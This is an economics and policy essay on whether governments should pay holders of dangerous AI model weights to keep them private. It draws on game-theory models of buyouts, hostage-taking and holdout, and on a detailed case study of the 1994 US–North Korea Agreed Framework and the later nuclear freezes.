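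Renting is sometimes better than buying. Whoever buys a forest has to guard it against illegal loggers or a government that might take it back, and this may be expensive for a distant buyer. In the 2013 version, renting is better if this cost is high, the value of cutting is high and the value of conservation is low. The published version, *The market for conservation and other hostages* (Harstad 2016, *Journal of Economic Theory*), keeps the central contradiction but no longer includes a low conservation value in the condition for renting. In both versions, Harstad predicts that countries will buy conservation at home and rent it abroad.

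Model weights held abroad are nearly impossible to guard in this way. At home, a government could pay a company once and then make it illegal to publish the model, which would be close to a sale.

### More than one payer

In Harstad's model, a release that harms many countries is harder to prevent than one that harms a single country, even though more countries have a reason to pay. Each country hopes that another will pay, so it takes a greater risk of release to make any of them act. At a price of 150 million dollars, two payers who would each lose 400 million face a release rate 18% higher than one payer would face alone. With ten such payers, the rate is 33% higher. If a total loss of 400 million is instead split evenly between two governments that don't coordinate, they face nearly six times the release rate that a single payer with the whole loss would face.

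Harstad later argued that this shared waiting is unstable. If one country becomes slightly more likely to pay, the others leave the paying to it, and the outcome is then the same as with a single payer. In the 2011 version, the country most likely to rent is one that cares relatively little about conservation, but in the 2013 version it is the one that cares most.

Forming a coalition is the natural remedy, and it works if the price stays the same. But a coalition has more to lose than any of its members, so a holder that can set the price will charge it more. Harstad finds that the members would then do better to leave the purchase to one country.

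### Assumptions behind the stalemate

How pessimistic the forecast is depends on who has the bargaining power and what happens when talks fail. In the 2011 model, the holder makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the payer has any bargaining power, the price falls to 44.4 million dollars and the payer buys at once, provided it is the only payer, contact costs nothing, and a failed negotiation leaves the holder no more likely to release than before. A modest cost of contact brings back some delay. If opening talks causes a government political trouble equivalent to 10 million dollars and bargaining power is equal, the price is 50 million dollars and the payer buys with a probability of 44% per period.

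The 2013 version gives both sides some bargaining power but assumes that the holder releases the weights if talks collapse. With equal power, the price is 220 million dollars and the chance of purchase is 19%, as shown in the table. A payer should therefore try to find out what the holder would do if talks failed. A company that is short of cash might publish the next day, while a richer one might go back to waiting. With the richer company, a payer that has any bargaining power has a good chance of a quick and cheap agreement.

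In the model, the payer can also choose not to negotiate. Harstad notes that the two sides would agree immediately if someone could force them to meet. A holder can announce a release date and write to ministries, but it can't make a government negotiate. It could advertise a low price to attract the payer, but the payer would have to trust it not to raise the price once talks had begun.

Finally, the hostage already exists when Harstad's game begins. He does not examine how commitment, reputation or uncertainty affects the incentive to take hostages. His results therefore apply to a company that has a powerful model for its own reasons, and leave open whether the prospect of payment would lead anyone else to build one.

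## How does paying one holder change what the others do?

Harstad's game begins with a powerful model that already exists. To see whether anyone would build one for the sake of payment, take a newcomer that has no model yet and must spend the build cost, k, before it can ask for anything. Let q be its chance of payment. With probability q it receives the price P. Otherwise it publishes the weights and gets the release value M. It therefore builds when

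qP + (1 − q)M > k.

In the running example, with M at 40 million dollars and k at 60 million, nobody builds without the prospect of payment. If holders can get 150 million for restraint, the condition becomes 150q + 40(1 − q) > 60, which holds once the chance of payment, q, exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. The threshold is this low because a newcomer would lose only 20 million if unpaid but gain 90 million if paid.

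### A fund for five payments

Suppose the payer announces a fund for five payments of 150 million dollars, awarded by lottery among everyone with a dangerous model. If 27 newcomers build models, each has an 18.5% chance of being paid, which is just enough to make building worthwhile. A 28th would lower the chance to 17.9%, so it stays out. The fund pays five of the 27, and the other 22 release their weights, because releasing earns each of them 40 million dollars and withholding earns nothing. Without the fund, none of the 27 would have built a model to release.

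The 27 newcomers spend 1.62 billion dollars building models. They collect 750 million from the fund and 880 million from publishing, for a combined profit of 10 million. Competition for the payments uses up almost everything the payer spends.

If five genuine releasers already have models when the fund opens, the total is still 27, of which 22 are newcomers. The payer had enough money for all five original holders, but the lottery will on average pay only one of them. If the payer instead dropped the limit and paid everyone who asked, each newcomer would be guaranteed a profit of 90 million dollars, and more would keep coming until the payer ran out of money or gave up.

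These numbers depend on several assumptions. Newcomers know the price and the number of payments, can see how many others are building, and care only about average profit. Every attempt to build succeeds. A holder earns nothing from a model it keeps private, and one payment permanently stops it from publishing. An unpaid holder gets the full 40 million dollars from publishing, however many others publish at the same time. Changing the assumptions one at a time gives very different results.

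| Assumption changed | Chance of payment a newcomer needs | Holders | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 27 | 22 |
| Publishing brings in only 10 million, because so many models appear at once | 36% | 13 | 8 |
| Demanding payment costs each holder 20 million in lost business | 36% | 13 | 8 |
| Half of all attempts to build fail | 73% | 6 | 1 |
| A model costs 150 million or more to build | No chance is high enough | 0 | 0 |

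The example also assumes that the payer still makes the five payments after seeing how many models there are. That makes sense if each model poses a separate danger. But if all 27 models have the same abilities, the 22 releases make those abilities public anyway, and the five payments achieve nothing. A sensible payer would then pay nobody, and newcomers who foresaw this would not build models.

### Entry for buyout

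Economists have studied the same incentive among ordinary companies. Rasmusen (1988), in *Entry for Buyout*, showed that a firm may enter a market where it could never profit by competing, because the established firm will pay to be rid of it. A textbook chapter, *Entry* (Rasmusen, 2003), gives an example in which one possible rival to an established firm would have to spend 300 on production capacity. Competition would then push prices so low that the rival earned only 299, so it would lose 1 by entering.

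The prospect of a buyout makes it profitable for the rival to enter the market. Entry costs the rival 300, and if both firms then compete, they earn 299 each, or 598 together. A single owner of both could restrict output and earn 1,424, so a buyout creates a gain of 826. If the two firms split that gain equally, the rival sells for 299 plus 413, or 712.

The established firm would like to promise never to buy a rival, but nobody would believe it, because refusing would cost the firm 413 once the rival has built its factory. Building spare capacity to threaten a price war doesn't help either, because the more ruinous the competition would be, the more the firm will pay to avoid it.

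A payer facing a finished model has the same difficulty. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, as in Harstad's model, the price is 220 million dollars, while a release would cost the payer 400 million. Even if the payer has promised never to reward speculators, paying this one saves it 180 million. A newcomer needs only an 11% chance of such a deal to justify building a model.

The comparison is imperfect. An established firm that buys a rival gets the rival's factory, whereas the payer gets a promise not to release the weights. In Rasmusen's example, customers also gain from the extra capacity, by slightly more than the two firms lose, but if a speculator spends 60 million dollars on a model and leaves it unused on its servers, no users benefit.

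Rasmusen also found that several potential entrants can discourage one another. Buying out one rival does little good if another is waiting, so the established firm will pay only a small price, and no rival wants to enter first. The same could happen with equally capable models. At 150 million dollars each, a payer that stands to lose 400 million would pay for the restraint of two holders but not three. A newcomer would then have to worry that two more might follow, leaving it unpaid. It could avoid this problem by building a model with a dangerous ability that no other model has, but that would hardly be better for the payer.

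### A reputation for refusing

If the price is 150 million dollars, newcomers stay out when they think the payer is at least 82% likely to refuse them, so the payer has to convince them that a refusal is that likely.

The German game theorist Reinhard Selten described the difficulty in the 1970s with a story about a chain store with branches in many towns. In each town, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. In Rasmusen's payoffs, the chain earns 100 in a town it has to itself, 50 if it shares the market and nothing if it starts a price war. The competitor earns 40 if the chain shares and loses 10 in a war. Intuitively, the chain should fight the first few competitors to frighten off the rest.

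*Reputation and Repeated Games* sets out Selten's argument against this for a chain with 20 markets. The chain will share the last market because it has no later competitors to deter. Everyone knows this, so fighting in the 19th market would not deter the last competitor, and the chain might as well share there too. The same reasoning applies to the 18th market and so on back to the first. Selten called the result a paradox because he expected sensible people to fight early on anyway.

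If a payer faces 20 newcomers in turn, each with a separately dangerous model, the argument implies that it will pay each of them 150 million dollars, or 3 billion in all. Refusing the first would cost the payer 250 million more than paying, since it would lose 400 million instead of 150 million. If that refusal deterred the other 19 from building their models, it would save the payer 2.85 billion. But the newcomers have no reason to be deterred, because they know the payer would give in to the last of them.

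David Kreps and Robert Wilson found a solution in 1982, which Rasmusen also explains. Suppose there is a small chance that the chain's manager enjoys price wars and will fight every time. A manager who cares only about profit can then gain by fighting early competitors, because others may think he enjoys price wars too. If he shares the market even once, competitors learn that he was bluffing and open shops in all the remaining towns. The bluff also weakens as fewer towns are left to protect.

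By this logic, a payer doesn't have to be certain to refuse, as long as newcomers think it might be the kind that always refuses. A government whose voters hate paying off threats could convince them, at least until its first payment becomes public. A fund due to close in two years would find that harder, because it has little future business to protect.

### Hostages

Selten also built a model of kidnapping, which *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) restates and extends. The kidnapper names a ransom and the family makes an offer. He gains nothing by killing the hostage, so if he were purely rational he would accept any sum, and the family would offer almost nothing. Selten therefore assumed that an offer below the ransom might anger the kidnapper into killing the hostage. The probability of this is *a* if the family offers nothing, and it falls steadily as the offer rises,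 reaching zero if the family pays in full.

Ignoring the chance of arrest, the largest ransom a kidnapper can get in full is a/(1 + a) times the family's loss, where a is the chance that he would carry out his threat out of spite if offered nothing. If a payer would lose 400 million dollars from a model's release and thinks there is a 20% chance that the holder would publish out of spite if offered nothing, the holder can get 66.7 million. That would cover a build cost of 60 million, so a newcomer might build a model it would gain nothing by publishing, if it could appear spiteful enough.

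In Selten's model, the police discourage kidnapping. The kidnapper does not act if his chance of capture, multiplied by the punishment, outweighs the ransom he expects to keep. A holder that may lawfully publish its weights faces no punishment, so only the cost of building the model discourages it. The family does not discourage kidnapping, because it deals with one kidnapper once and has no reason to consider the next family.

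A government does have to think about the next case. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit in advance to never negotiating with hostage-takers. In their model, as Sandler and Arce (2003) describe it in *Terrorism & game theory*, the government first decides how much to spend on security, which affects the chance that an attack fails. The terrorists then decide whether to attack. If they take hostages, the government either gives in or refuses. It learns how bad the consequences of refusing would be only when it knows who the hostages are.

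Lapan and Sandler found that a pledge never to negotiate deters terrorists only if they believe it, the cost of refusing is known, hostage-takers gain only from concessions, and security spending is high enough to make attacks fail. Each of these conditions is doubtful in practice. For instance, a group may want publicity or martyrdom, which it gets even if the government refuses. The equivalent for model weights is a newcomer that values release at more than the cost of building the model. If M were 70 million dollars instead of 40 million, the newcomer would build and publish whether or not anyone ever paid.

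The pledge also fails if the terrorists capture someone important enough. Sandler and Arce give two examples of governments that publicly opposed concessions. Israel was prepared to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren seized at Maalot in 1974, and the Reagan administration traded arms for three American hostages in 1985 and 1986. Such concessions may do harm later, since *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) estimated that terrorists' negotiating successes encouraged further kidnappings.

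One very dangerous model could end a policy of refusal in the same way. Suppose a holder asks 150 million dollars not to release a model. If the release would do 400 million dollars of harm, refusing is worthwhile if it prevents at least two later payments. If the release would do 4 billion dollars of harm, refusing has to prevent at least 26, so a payer that has refused for years might reasonably make an exception.

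The possibility of an exception is enough to attract newcomers who will probably not qualify for it. Suppose everyone expects the payer to refuse unless the harm would exceed 1 billion dollars, and each newcomer thinks its model has a 20% chance of being that dangerous. Since 20% is more than 2/11, they all build. If ten build and the estimate is right, about two receive payment and the other eight publish. Newcomers would also have a reason to make their models more dangerous, which they do not have in Harstad's model, where the payer is patient and the price is fixed.

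Sandler and Arce mention a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty as ways to stop a government from breaking its pledge. A law against restraint payments would work similarly. It would also force the payer to refuse a holder who wanted $50 million to keep a model private and would otherwise release it, causing $4 billion of harm.

A policy of refusing to pay is harder to maintain when there are several possible payers. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) adapted the models of Selten and of Lapan and Sandler to ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A government that repeatedly faces hostage-takers suffers from the later hostage-taking its payments encourage, whereas a company that pays a ransom gets its files back and most of the later attacks fall on others. Similarly, if ten governments each run the same risk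 of being the next target, a government that pays to stop a release can expect to bear only a tenth of the cost of the next demand.

*"Extortionality" in Ransomware Attacks*, a theoretical study, found that a tax or subsidy meant to make victims consider one another when deciding whether to pay a ransom may leave them more willing to pay than before if attackers adapt to it. In that case, a ban on paying may be the only remedy. A ban on restraint payments would have to cover every government with a reason to pay, and no authority could impose one on all of them.

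### The last holder to sign

Existing holders can also change their behaviour when they learn that others are getting paid. Suppose five holders have equally capable models, so that restraint is worth 400 million dollars to the payer only if all five comply. Each would gain 40 million by releasing its model, or 200 million in total. If the payer gave each holder 60 million, every holder would be 20 million better off than if it had released, and the payer would spend 300 million to avoid a loss of 400 million.

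But each holder knows that the deal is worthless unless it takes part. If all five ask for 100 million dollars each, the total is 500 million and the payer gives up. All five then publish and get 40 million each, less than the 60 million each could have had by asking for that amount.

Signing up the holders one at a time makes matters worse. After paying four of them 60 million each, the payer has spent 240 million and still faces the whole loss of 400 million if the fifth publishes. The fifth can therefore demand almost 400 million, which gives every holder a reason to wait and sign last. The payer could avoid wasting the 240 million by making all payments conditional on every holder signing, but any holder could still ask for too much.

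Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta (2009), in *Transparency, Complementarity and Holdout*, model a buyer who needs something from every one of several sellers, such as a railway company that needs land from several farmers. The two sides take turns making offers, and the buyer can walk away at any time. If everyone can see all the buyer's offers, the buyer can reach a quick deal and keep nearly half of the gain, though talks can also fail. If each seller sees only its own offer, the buyer abandons the project at once. The results differ because sellers believe a threat to walk away only if they know that the buyer hasn't secretly signed up most of the others.

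Holdout is less of a problem when the buyer can manage without the last seller. Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta found that if a project lacking only one seller is worth more than half as much as the complete one, the buyer can get a deal even with secret offers. This might apply to model weights if the fifth holder's model were much weaker than the others.

Kominers and Weyl argue in *Holdout in the Assembly of Complements* (2012) that no arrangement that fully respects sellers' property rights can solve the holdout problem. Governments that need land for a road often use compulsory purchase instead, although this can lead to wasteful and unfair projects. A government could similarly compel its own companies but not holders abroad, who would then be well placed to be the last to sign.

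Newcomers make holdout worse. Each one adds 40 million dollars to the minimum the payer must spend to get everyone to agree. With ten equally capable holders, that minimum reaches 400 million, so even if every holder asked only for what it would give up, the payer would do no better by paying than by accepting the release.

### What might keep newcomers away

Defenders of restraint payments can reply that few actors could respond to the incentive. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than the 60 million in the example. A cheap model would not earn a payment, because its release has to add to the danger from models already public. The newcomer also has to finish before somebody else publishes an equally capable model. If there is an even chance that somebody else publishes first, a newcomer who would otherwise have a 30% chance of payment has only a 15%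 chance, which is too low to justify the investment in the example.

This reply is fairly strong for models built from scratch, provided that the price doesn't rise as fast as the cost. It is weaker where there are cheaper ways to get a dangerous model. A newcomer might steal someone else's model, or download published weights and fine-tune them for a specialised task such as designing pathogens. A company that already has a powerful private model can simply announce that it is thinking of publishing. This costs it almost nothing, so even a small chance of payment makes the announcement worthwhile. If 30 such companies applied to the fund for five payments, the chance of payment would fall below 17% and no speculator would build a model, but the payer would be wasting its money on companies that were bluffing.

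Secrecy could also limit entry. If outsiders think there is a 25% chance that a payment scheme exists and a 50% chance that it would pay them, their chance of being paid is 12.5%, and they stay out. A leak that confirmed the scheme would raise it to 50%. Money from a legislature or a listed company is hard to hide for long. Secrecy is least suitable for a deal with several holders, where Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta found that hidden offers cause talks to collapse. A payer could more easily hide a single payment to one holder.

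A publicly announced payment won't necessarily attract imitators if it depends on circumstances they can't reproduce. For example, a payer might compensate a developer for breaking an old promise to its customers, which no newcomer could have made. But this works only if outsiders understand and believe the reason. If they think the developer was paid because its model was dangerous, they will expect to be paid too.

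Finally, many holders want other things from the payer. A company that sells to a government, or needs its permission to buy chips, could lose more by threatening it than it would gain from a restraint payment. If a demand would cost a newcomer 90 million dollars in lost business, even a certain payment of 150 million would only cover the cost of building. This protection works only if the holder values the relationship and the payer is willing to end it. A state already under heavy sanctions has much less to lose, and might make a threat partly in the hope of getting them lifted.

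## Did the 1994 Agreed Framework reward North Korea for a threat?

In March 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The country was poor, short of energy and already under American sanctions. Nineteen months later it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States, promising to freeze and eventually dismantle the reactors that could supply it with plutonium for bombs. In return, it would get fuel oil, two modern power reactors and better relations with Washington. Critics have since called the deal a payment to a blackmailer, while its defenders say it worked until both sides neglected it.

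### The crisis of 1993–94

North Korea had joined the NPT in 1985, which committed it not to build nuclear weapons. The next year it started a small reactor at Yongbyon, and it later began work on two much larger ones. Such reactors produce plutonium in their fuel, and a separate plant can extract it in a step called reprocessing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, found signs that North Korea had reprocessed plutonium at least three times between 1989 and 1991. As Aoki recounts in *The Domestic Politics of Implementation* (2018), the agency asked for special inspections in February 1993. North Korea refused, and then made its announcement about the treaty.

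Three months later, North Korean negotiators proposed giving up their reactors if the West supplied light-water reactors, a common type that has to shut down before anyone can remove its fuel, which makes cheating easier to detect. But the crisis worsened. In May 1994, North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the small reactor, destroying evidence of how much plutonium it had made. American officials feared that North Korea would soon have enough plutonium for five or six bombs. They considered an air strike on Yongbyon, sought United Nations sanctions and discussed sending more troops to South Korea. North Korea replied that it would treat sanctions as an act of war.

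Former American president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June on his own initiative and got the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, to promise that the inspectors could stay. Talks resumed, and the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October.

### What each side delivered

The United States, Japan and South Korea set up a consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), to build the reactors and ship the oil. This table, based mainly on Aoki's account, compares the promises with the situation at the end of 2002, when the deal collapsed.

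| Promise | Position at the end of 2002 |
|---|---|
| Two light-water reactors, 2,000 megawatts in all, by a target date of 2003 | Builders had just begun pouring concrete |
| 150,000 tons of heavy fuel oil by October 1995, then 500,000 tons a year | The oil had arrived, often late, until the United States stopped it |
| Lower barriers to trade within three months | The United States had eased a few sanctions in January 1995 and announced wider relief in September 1999 |
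| Liaison offices in both capitals | Neither had opened |
| A formal assurance against nuclear attack | The United States had given assurances only in political statements |
| North Korea freezes its reactors and reprocessing plant under inspection | The freeze had held for eight years |
| North Korea admits full inspections once much of the first new reactor is built, and dismantles the old ones later | Construction had not reached that stage |

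KEDO expected the reactors to cost 4.6 billion dollars. South Korea agreed to pay 70%, Japan agreed to pay about 1 billion dollars, and the European Union promised a small sum. According to Aoki, the members never settled who would pay the rest. The United States took responsibility for the oil. The Clinton administration expected the oil to cost 50 million dollars a year but told Congress it would spend no more than 30 million on KEDO. It hoped other countries would cover the difference. They didn't, so KEDO went into debt and oil deliveries fell behind schedule. In 1997, KEDO needed 15 months to deliver a year's worth of oil.

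The reactors fell much further behind. KEDO and North Korea signed their supply agreement nine months late, partly because North Korea objected to calling the reactors South Korean. Excavation for the reactor buildings began only in September 2001, according to NTI's *Geumho-Jigu Light Water Reactor Site*. The project was 34.5% complete when KEDO ended it in May 2006, The Asia Business Daily reports.

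North Korea therefore received much less than the headline price. Manyin and Nikitin (2014), in *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*, put American spending through KEDO at $403.7 million, or about $50 million a year while the deal lasted. America's allies spent nearly $2 billion on the first reactor, but North Korea got only an unfinished building from it.

### How much plutonium the freeze prevented

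The small reactor could make up to one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, so eight years of freeze prevented at most eight bombs' worth. Most of the benefit came from halting construction of two larger reactors. *Breach of Contract in Korea* (Cirincione and Wolfsthal, 1998) puts their potential output at 10 to 12 bombs' worth a year, and *Normalization by Other Means* (Lawrence, 2020) puts it at around 30. Nobody knows when North Korea would have finished them, but if they had run for only the last three years of the freeze, they would have made enough plutonium for 30 to 36 bombs by the first estimate and about 90 by the second.

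The freeze only delayed the use of the plutonium already in the 8,000 rods. North Korea kept them in storage under IAEA monitoring and reprocessed them after the agreement collapsed. But by then the two larger, unfinished reactors had decayed into ruins. Lawrence calculates that North Korea had given up more than 98% of its emerging capacity to produce plutonium. Those two reactors accounted for 250 of the planned 255 megawatts, so the figure mostly measures plutonium the country had not yet begun to make.

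North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. DW reported estimates by the research institute SIPRI that by 2026 the country had about 60 assembled warheads and material for at least 30 more. In August 2026, a few days after President Trump had put the number at 57, South Korea's defence minister put it at 80 to 120, but i24NEWS's *South Korea estimates North Korea holds up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026) notes that he took this range from private research groups. The programme is still growing. The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009, but its head said in November 2026 that North Korea had built another extension to its original uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

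The deal delayed North Korea from becoming a nuclear power but did not prevent it. It probably also kept the country's arsenal smaller for some years afterwards.

### Did North Korea profit from the crisis?

Whether North Korea made an offer or a threat depends on the baseline. It would probably have kept making plutonium if nobody had paid it, so compared with what it was likely to do, it was offering real restraint. But it had already promised in the NPT not to build nuclear weapons, and by that standard it was threatening to break its promise unless it was paid.

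Plunk (1994) argued against the deal in *The Clinton Nuclear Deal with Pyongyang*, two weeks after the signing. North Korea, Plunk wrote, would get oil, trade and recognition early but keep its fuel rods for at least eight years and its reactors for about ten, so it could cause another crisis whenever it liked. Plunk also warned that other governments would learn to ask for benefits first and make concessions later.

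The dates do not suggest that North Korea was a speculator, in the earlier sense of building its reactors in order to trade them away. The small reactor was running in 1986, two years before the Reagan administration made its first modest concessions and seven years before anyone discussed a trade.

North Korea may still have provoked the crisis to get better terms. In March 1994, an American official told the Senate that North Korea would have to accept special inspections before the United States reciprocated. By October, after North Korea had unloaded its reactor's fuel rods, the United States had agreed to start sending oil at once and wait at least five years for those inspections. This is good evidence that escalation helped North Korea. But the central exchange of old reactors for new ones had been under discussion since the summer of 1993, so escalation seems to have brought the benefits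 forward more than it changed them.

North Korea was under pressure too. Wit, Poneman and Gallucci (2004), in *Lessons From The Agreed Framework*, argue that the threat of sanctions and the military build-up helped make it back down, and that Carter gave it a way to do so without humiliation. They advise combining rewards with penalties, because a government that receives only offers will conclude that the other side is desperate and raise its demands, while one that receives only threats will see no benefit in complying. All three had served in the American government, and Gallucci led the negotiations, so they were partly judging their own work.

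Scholars of sanctions had expected adversaries to rarely offer each other rewards. Martin (2002), in *Rewarding North Korea*, attributes the Agreed Framework, an exception, partly to the lack of workable alternatives and the low cost to the United States. These reasons suggest that a payer is most likely to buy restraint when it can't safely use force and others will pay most of the cost, largely regardless of whether the recipient deserves the money.

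### Cheating, hedging and late deliveries

In 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea had been secretly working on enriching uranium, another way to make bomb material, for about five years. American officials confronted the North Koreans in October and later said the North Koreans had admitted it, but North Korea denied having done so. KEDO suspended the oil shipments in November. North Korea then removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and restarted the small reactor.

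The Agreed Framework committed North Korea to carrying out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned uranium enrichment, and to remaining under the NPT's safeguards. The Bush administration therefore had good grounds for calling the North's enrichment programme a breach, even though the Framework itself did not mention enrichment.

It is harder to say whether North Korea meant to cheat from the start. Lawrence thinks it did not, because in 1993 plutonium was its quickest and surest route to a large arsenal, while its enrichment work had not gone beyond modest studies. A government determined to have the bomb would be unlikely to give up plutonium to buy time for enrichment. The available intelligence suggests that the enrichment programme was dormant until 1997. Lawrence believes that North Korea revived it as a hedge because it had begun to doubt that the United States would honour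 the agreement.

The timing is consistent with North Korea hedging in case the other side did not deliver. By 1997 the oil was running months late, most American sanctions were still in place and nobody had started on the reactor buildings. But the timing could also fit a government that had noticed that the inspectors were watching plutonium. The payer faces a secret weapons programme in both cases, but the remedy differs. Paying on time might discourage a government from hedging, but it would not stop one that had planned to cheat all along.

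Aoki finds that domestic politics did much of the damage to the agreement on the American side. Republicans, most of whom disliked the deal, won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing. William Perry, then defence secretary, told Aoki that the president thought a normal relationship would do him too much political harm, so "We did not try to build a relationship with North Korea." Perry believed that North Korea would have responded if the administration had tried. John Bolton, an official in the next administration, later described the intelligence about North Korea's uranium enrichment as "the hammer I had been looking for".

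North Korea caused some of the delays. It argued over the name of the reactors, and its poor infrastructure slowed the builders. According to Gallucci, it was also reluctant to accept an American liaison office because it feared spies. Aoki does not claim that prompt American deliveries would have led North Korea to disarm.

The United States also added demands that went beyond the deal. After North Korea launched a three-stage missile in August 1998, the Senate soon made the oil money conditional on an end to certain missile exports, which the 1994 deal had not covered. Martin argues that political pressures on both sides turned a limited bargain about reactors into a demand for a complete change in the relationship. A payer who adds conditions like this gives the recipient a reason to doubt that the terms of any deal are final.

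### Why reactors rather than power stations?

North Korea insisted on light-water reactors, although it knew that it could not fuel or run them without foreign help. If it had mainly wanted electricity, coal or oil power stations would have been a better choice, because they were cheaper and quicker to build and easier to connect to its weak grid. Lawrence bases his interpretation of the deal on this puzzle.

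He begins with a commitment problem. Plutonium was the main reason the United States was talking to North Korea. Once the old reactors were gone, the Americans would have little reason to keep any promise of normal relations, and North Korea would have nothing left to bargain with. Neither a written guarantee nor a shipment of food would solve this.

A half-built reactor might give both sides a reason to keep the agreement. Construction accounts for about 70% of the cost of nuclear power, so the builders spend most of the money before they sell any electricity and then have a stake in keeping the plant running for decades. North Korea would depend on foreign fuel, expertise and accident insurance, and its suppliers could shut down much of its industry by withholding them. Gallucci told Lawrence that the reactors would have meant the United States was "hardwired in".

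KEDO's supply agreement tied each side's steps to the other's. KEDO would first build much of one reactor without its nuclear parts, and North Korea would allow full inspections. As the nuclear parts arrived, North Korea would begin sending its spent fuel rods abroad. It would start dismantling its old reactors when the first new one was finished, and finish dismantling them when the second was completed. Either side could withdraw at any stage, but the later it withdrew, the more it would lose.

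On this reading, a payment can fail because the payer spends too little on it. Congress saw the reactors as a bribe and refused to put American money into them. Japanese and South Korean money could build the same plant and supply the same electricity, but if the reactors were meant to give the United States something to lose, having others pay for them defeated that purpose. The Bush administration could abandon the project and lose little.

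Lawrence's theory explains why North Korea argued for so long over who would supply the reactors and in what order the steps would happen. It also fits a 2006 North Korean statement that called the reactors "a physical guarantee". However, his evidence about the regime's motives comes largely from American negotiators and North Korean declarations, and two of the Americans he interviewed saw the choice of reactors as a North Korean whim. Another possible explanation is that choosing reactors let North Korea delay disarmament. A coal-fired power station might have been ready in a few years, but reactors that took a decade to build let North Korea keep its old ones for a decade, as Plunk complained.

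### Selling the same restraint again

Even if North Korea wanted a lasting relationship more than a bribe, it could still demand further payment. Wit and colleagues define blackmail as demanding payment not to do harm, and demanding it more than once for keeping the same commitments. Three later episodes come close to meeting this definition.

In 1998, American intelligence agencies reported a huge underground construction site at Kumchang-ri, near Yongbyon, that they suspected housed a secret nuclear plant. *Lessons of the Agreed Framework for Using Engagement as a Nonproliferation Tool* (Martin, 1999) reports that North Korea let American inspectors in by May 1999 and that they found no current evidence of a revived nuclear programme. American food aid rose from 200,000 tons in the 1998 budget year to 695,194 tons in 1999, then fell to 265,000 tons in 2000. The extra food in 1999 was worth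 about $149 million, more than twice what the United States spent on KEDO that year.

If the United States gave the food in exchange for access to the suspicious underground site, North Korea received more for allowing the inspection than for a year of freezing its reactors. The single large jump in aid in the year of the inspection makes such an exchange plausible. But North Korea was also suffering a famine, which by some estimates killed as many as two million people in 1997 and 1998, so the United States had another reason to send food. The aid figures alone can't separate the two motives.

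The 2007 deal is clearer evidence. Less than a year after its first nuclear test, North Korea again agreed to shut down its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon in exchange for fuel oil. Manyin and Nikitin count $146 million of American spending on that oil and $45 million on disabling the plant. The United States was paying a second time for a freeze of the same site, although disabling the equipment went further than the 1994 freeze had. North Korea could argue that the first deal had lapsed because the Americans stopped paying in 2002. But a deal that works like a rental lets the holder ask for new payment after every dispute. The arrangement ended in 2009, when North Korea left the talks after the United Nations Security Council condemned a rocket launch. It then tested a second nuclear device.

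In February 2012, North Korea promised to suspend tests and admit monitors, and the United States promised 240,000 tons of food. Less than three weeks later, North Korea announced a satellite launch, which American officials had warned would break the deal. North Korea went ahead with the launch in April, and the United States suspended the food aid before delivering any. The United States lost almost nothing because the food was to come after North Korea's restraint had begun.

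North Korea offered to dismantle Yongbyon yet again before the 2019 summit in Hanoi, which ended without a deal. It may no longer be willing to give up its whole programme, whatever it is offered. In September 2026 Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, called the country's nuclear status "absolute" (Park, *Kim Yo Jong slams IAEA critics*, 2026). Experts cited in the Straits Times's *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) think North Korea wants recognition as a nuclear state so that it can demand an end to United Nations sanctions.

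### What one case can show

Whether the payment was worth making depends on what would have happened without the deal, which nobody can know for certain. North Korea might have finished its large reactors and built dozens of bombs. The United States might have attacked Yongbyon and started a war. Sanctions might also have forced a cheaper agreement.

North Korea's later conduct weakens the claim that payment caused the threats. The United States gave it virtually no aid in the five years after early 2009, yet North Korea tested another device in 2013 and later built a much larger arsenal. It evidently had reasons to arm itself other than American oil. This doesn't prove that the earlier payments were harmless, because a government that has been paid before may keep hoping for a better offer.

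The case does show, more narrowly, that it is possible to buy restraint from an adversary. North Korea kept a valuable freeze for eight years under inspection. It also pursued another route to nuclear weapons during the freeze, and later sold a new freeze at the same site.

Wit and colleagues conclude that a good agreement should leave the payer better off for every day the other side complies, and not much worse off if the other side cheats. The plutonium freeze roughly met that standard. Every year without plutonium production meant fewer bombs later, and the United States could stop the oil shipments when it lost confidence in the deal.

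### From reactors to model weights

A restraint payment for model weights could fail in some of the same ways. A legislature might underfund it or add new conditions. A holder that agreed to keep one model private might train another that the contract did not cover, much as North Korea turned from plutonium to uranium.

Verifying a deal not to release model weights would be very different. Inspectors could seal a reactor and count its fuel rods, and satellites could show whether it was running, but no comparable check can rule out a hidden copy of a model. However, an open release is obvious as soon as it happens, whereas American agencies took years to conclude that North Korea was enriching uranium.

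North Korea's two large reactors also decayed while idle during the freeze and became useless without anyone dismantling them, so the payer got some permanent disarmament for a temporary payment. Paying someone to withhold model weights would not have this benefit, because files do not deteriorate as reactors do.

The most important difference is that a government can shut down a reactor it has restarted. When the Agreed Framework collapsed, North Korea resumed making plutonium, but the United States could still buy another freeze five years later. If a holder published its weights during a similar quarrel over late payments, no later payment could make them secret again.

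## What does sanctions relief for Iran show about buying restraint?

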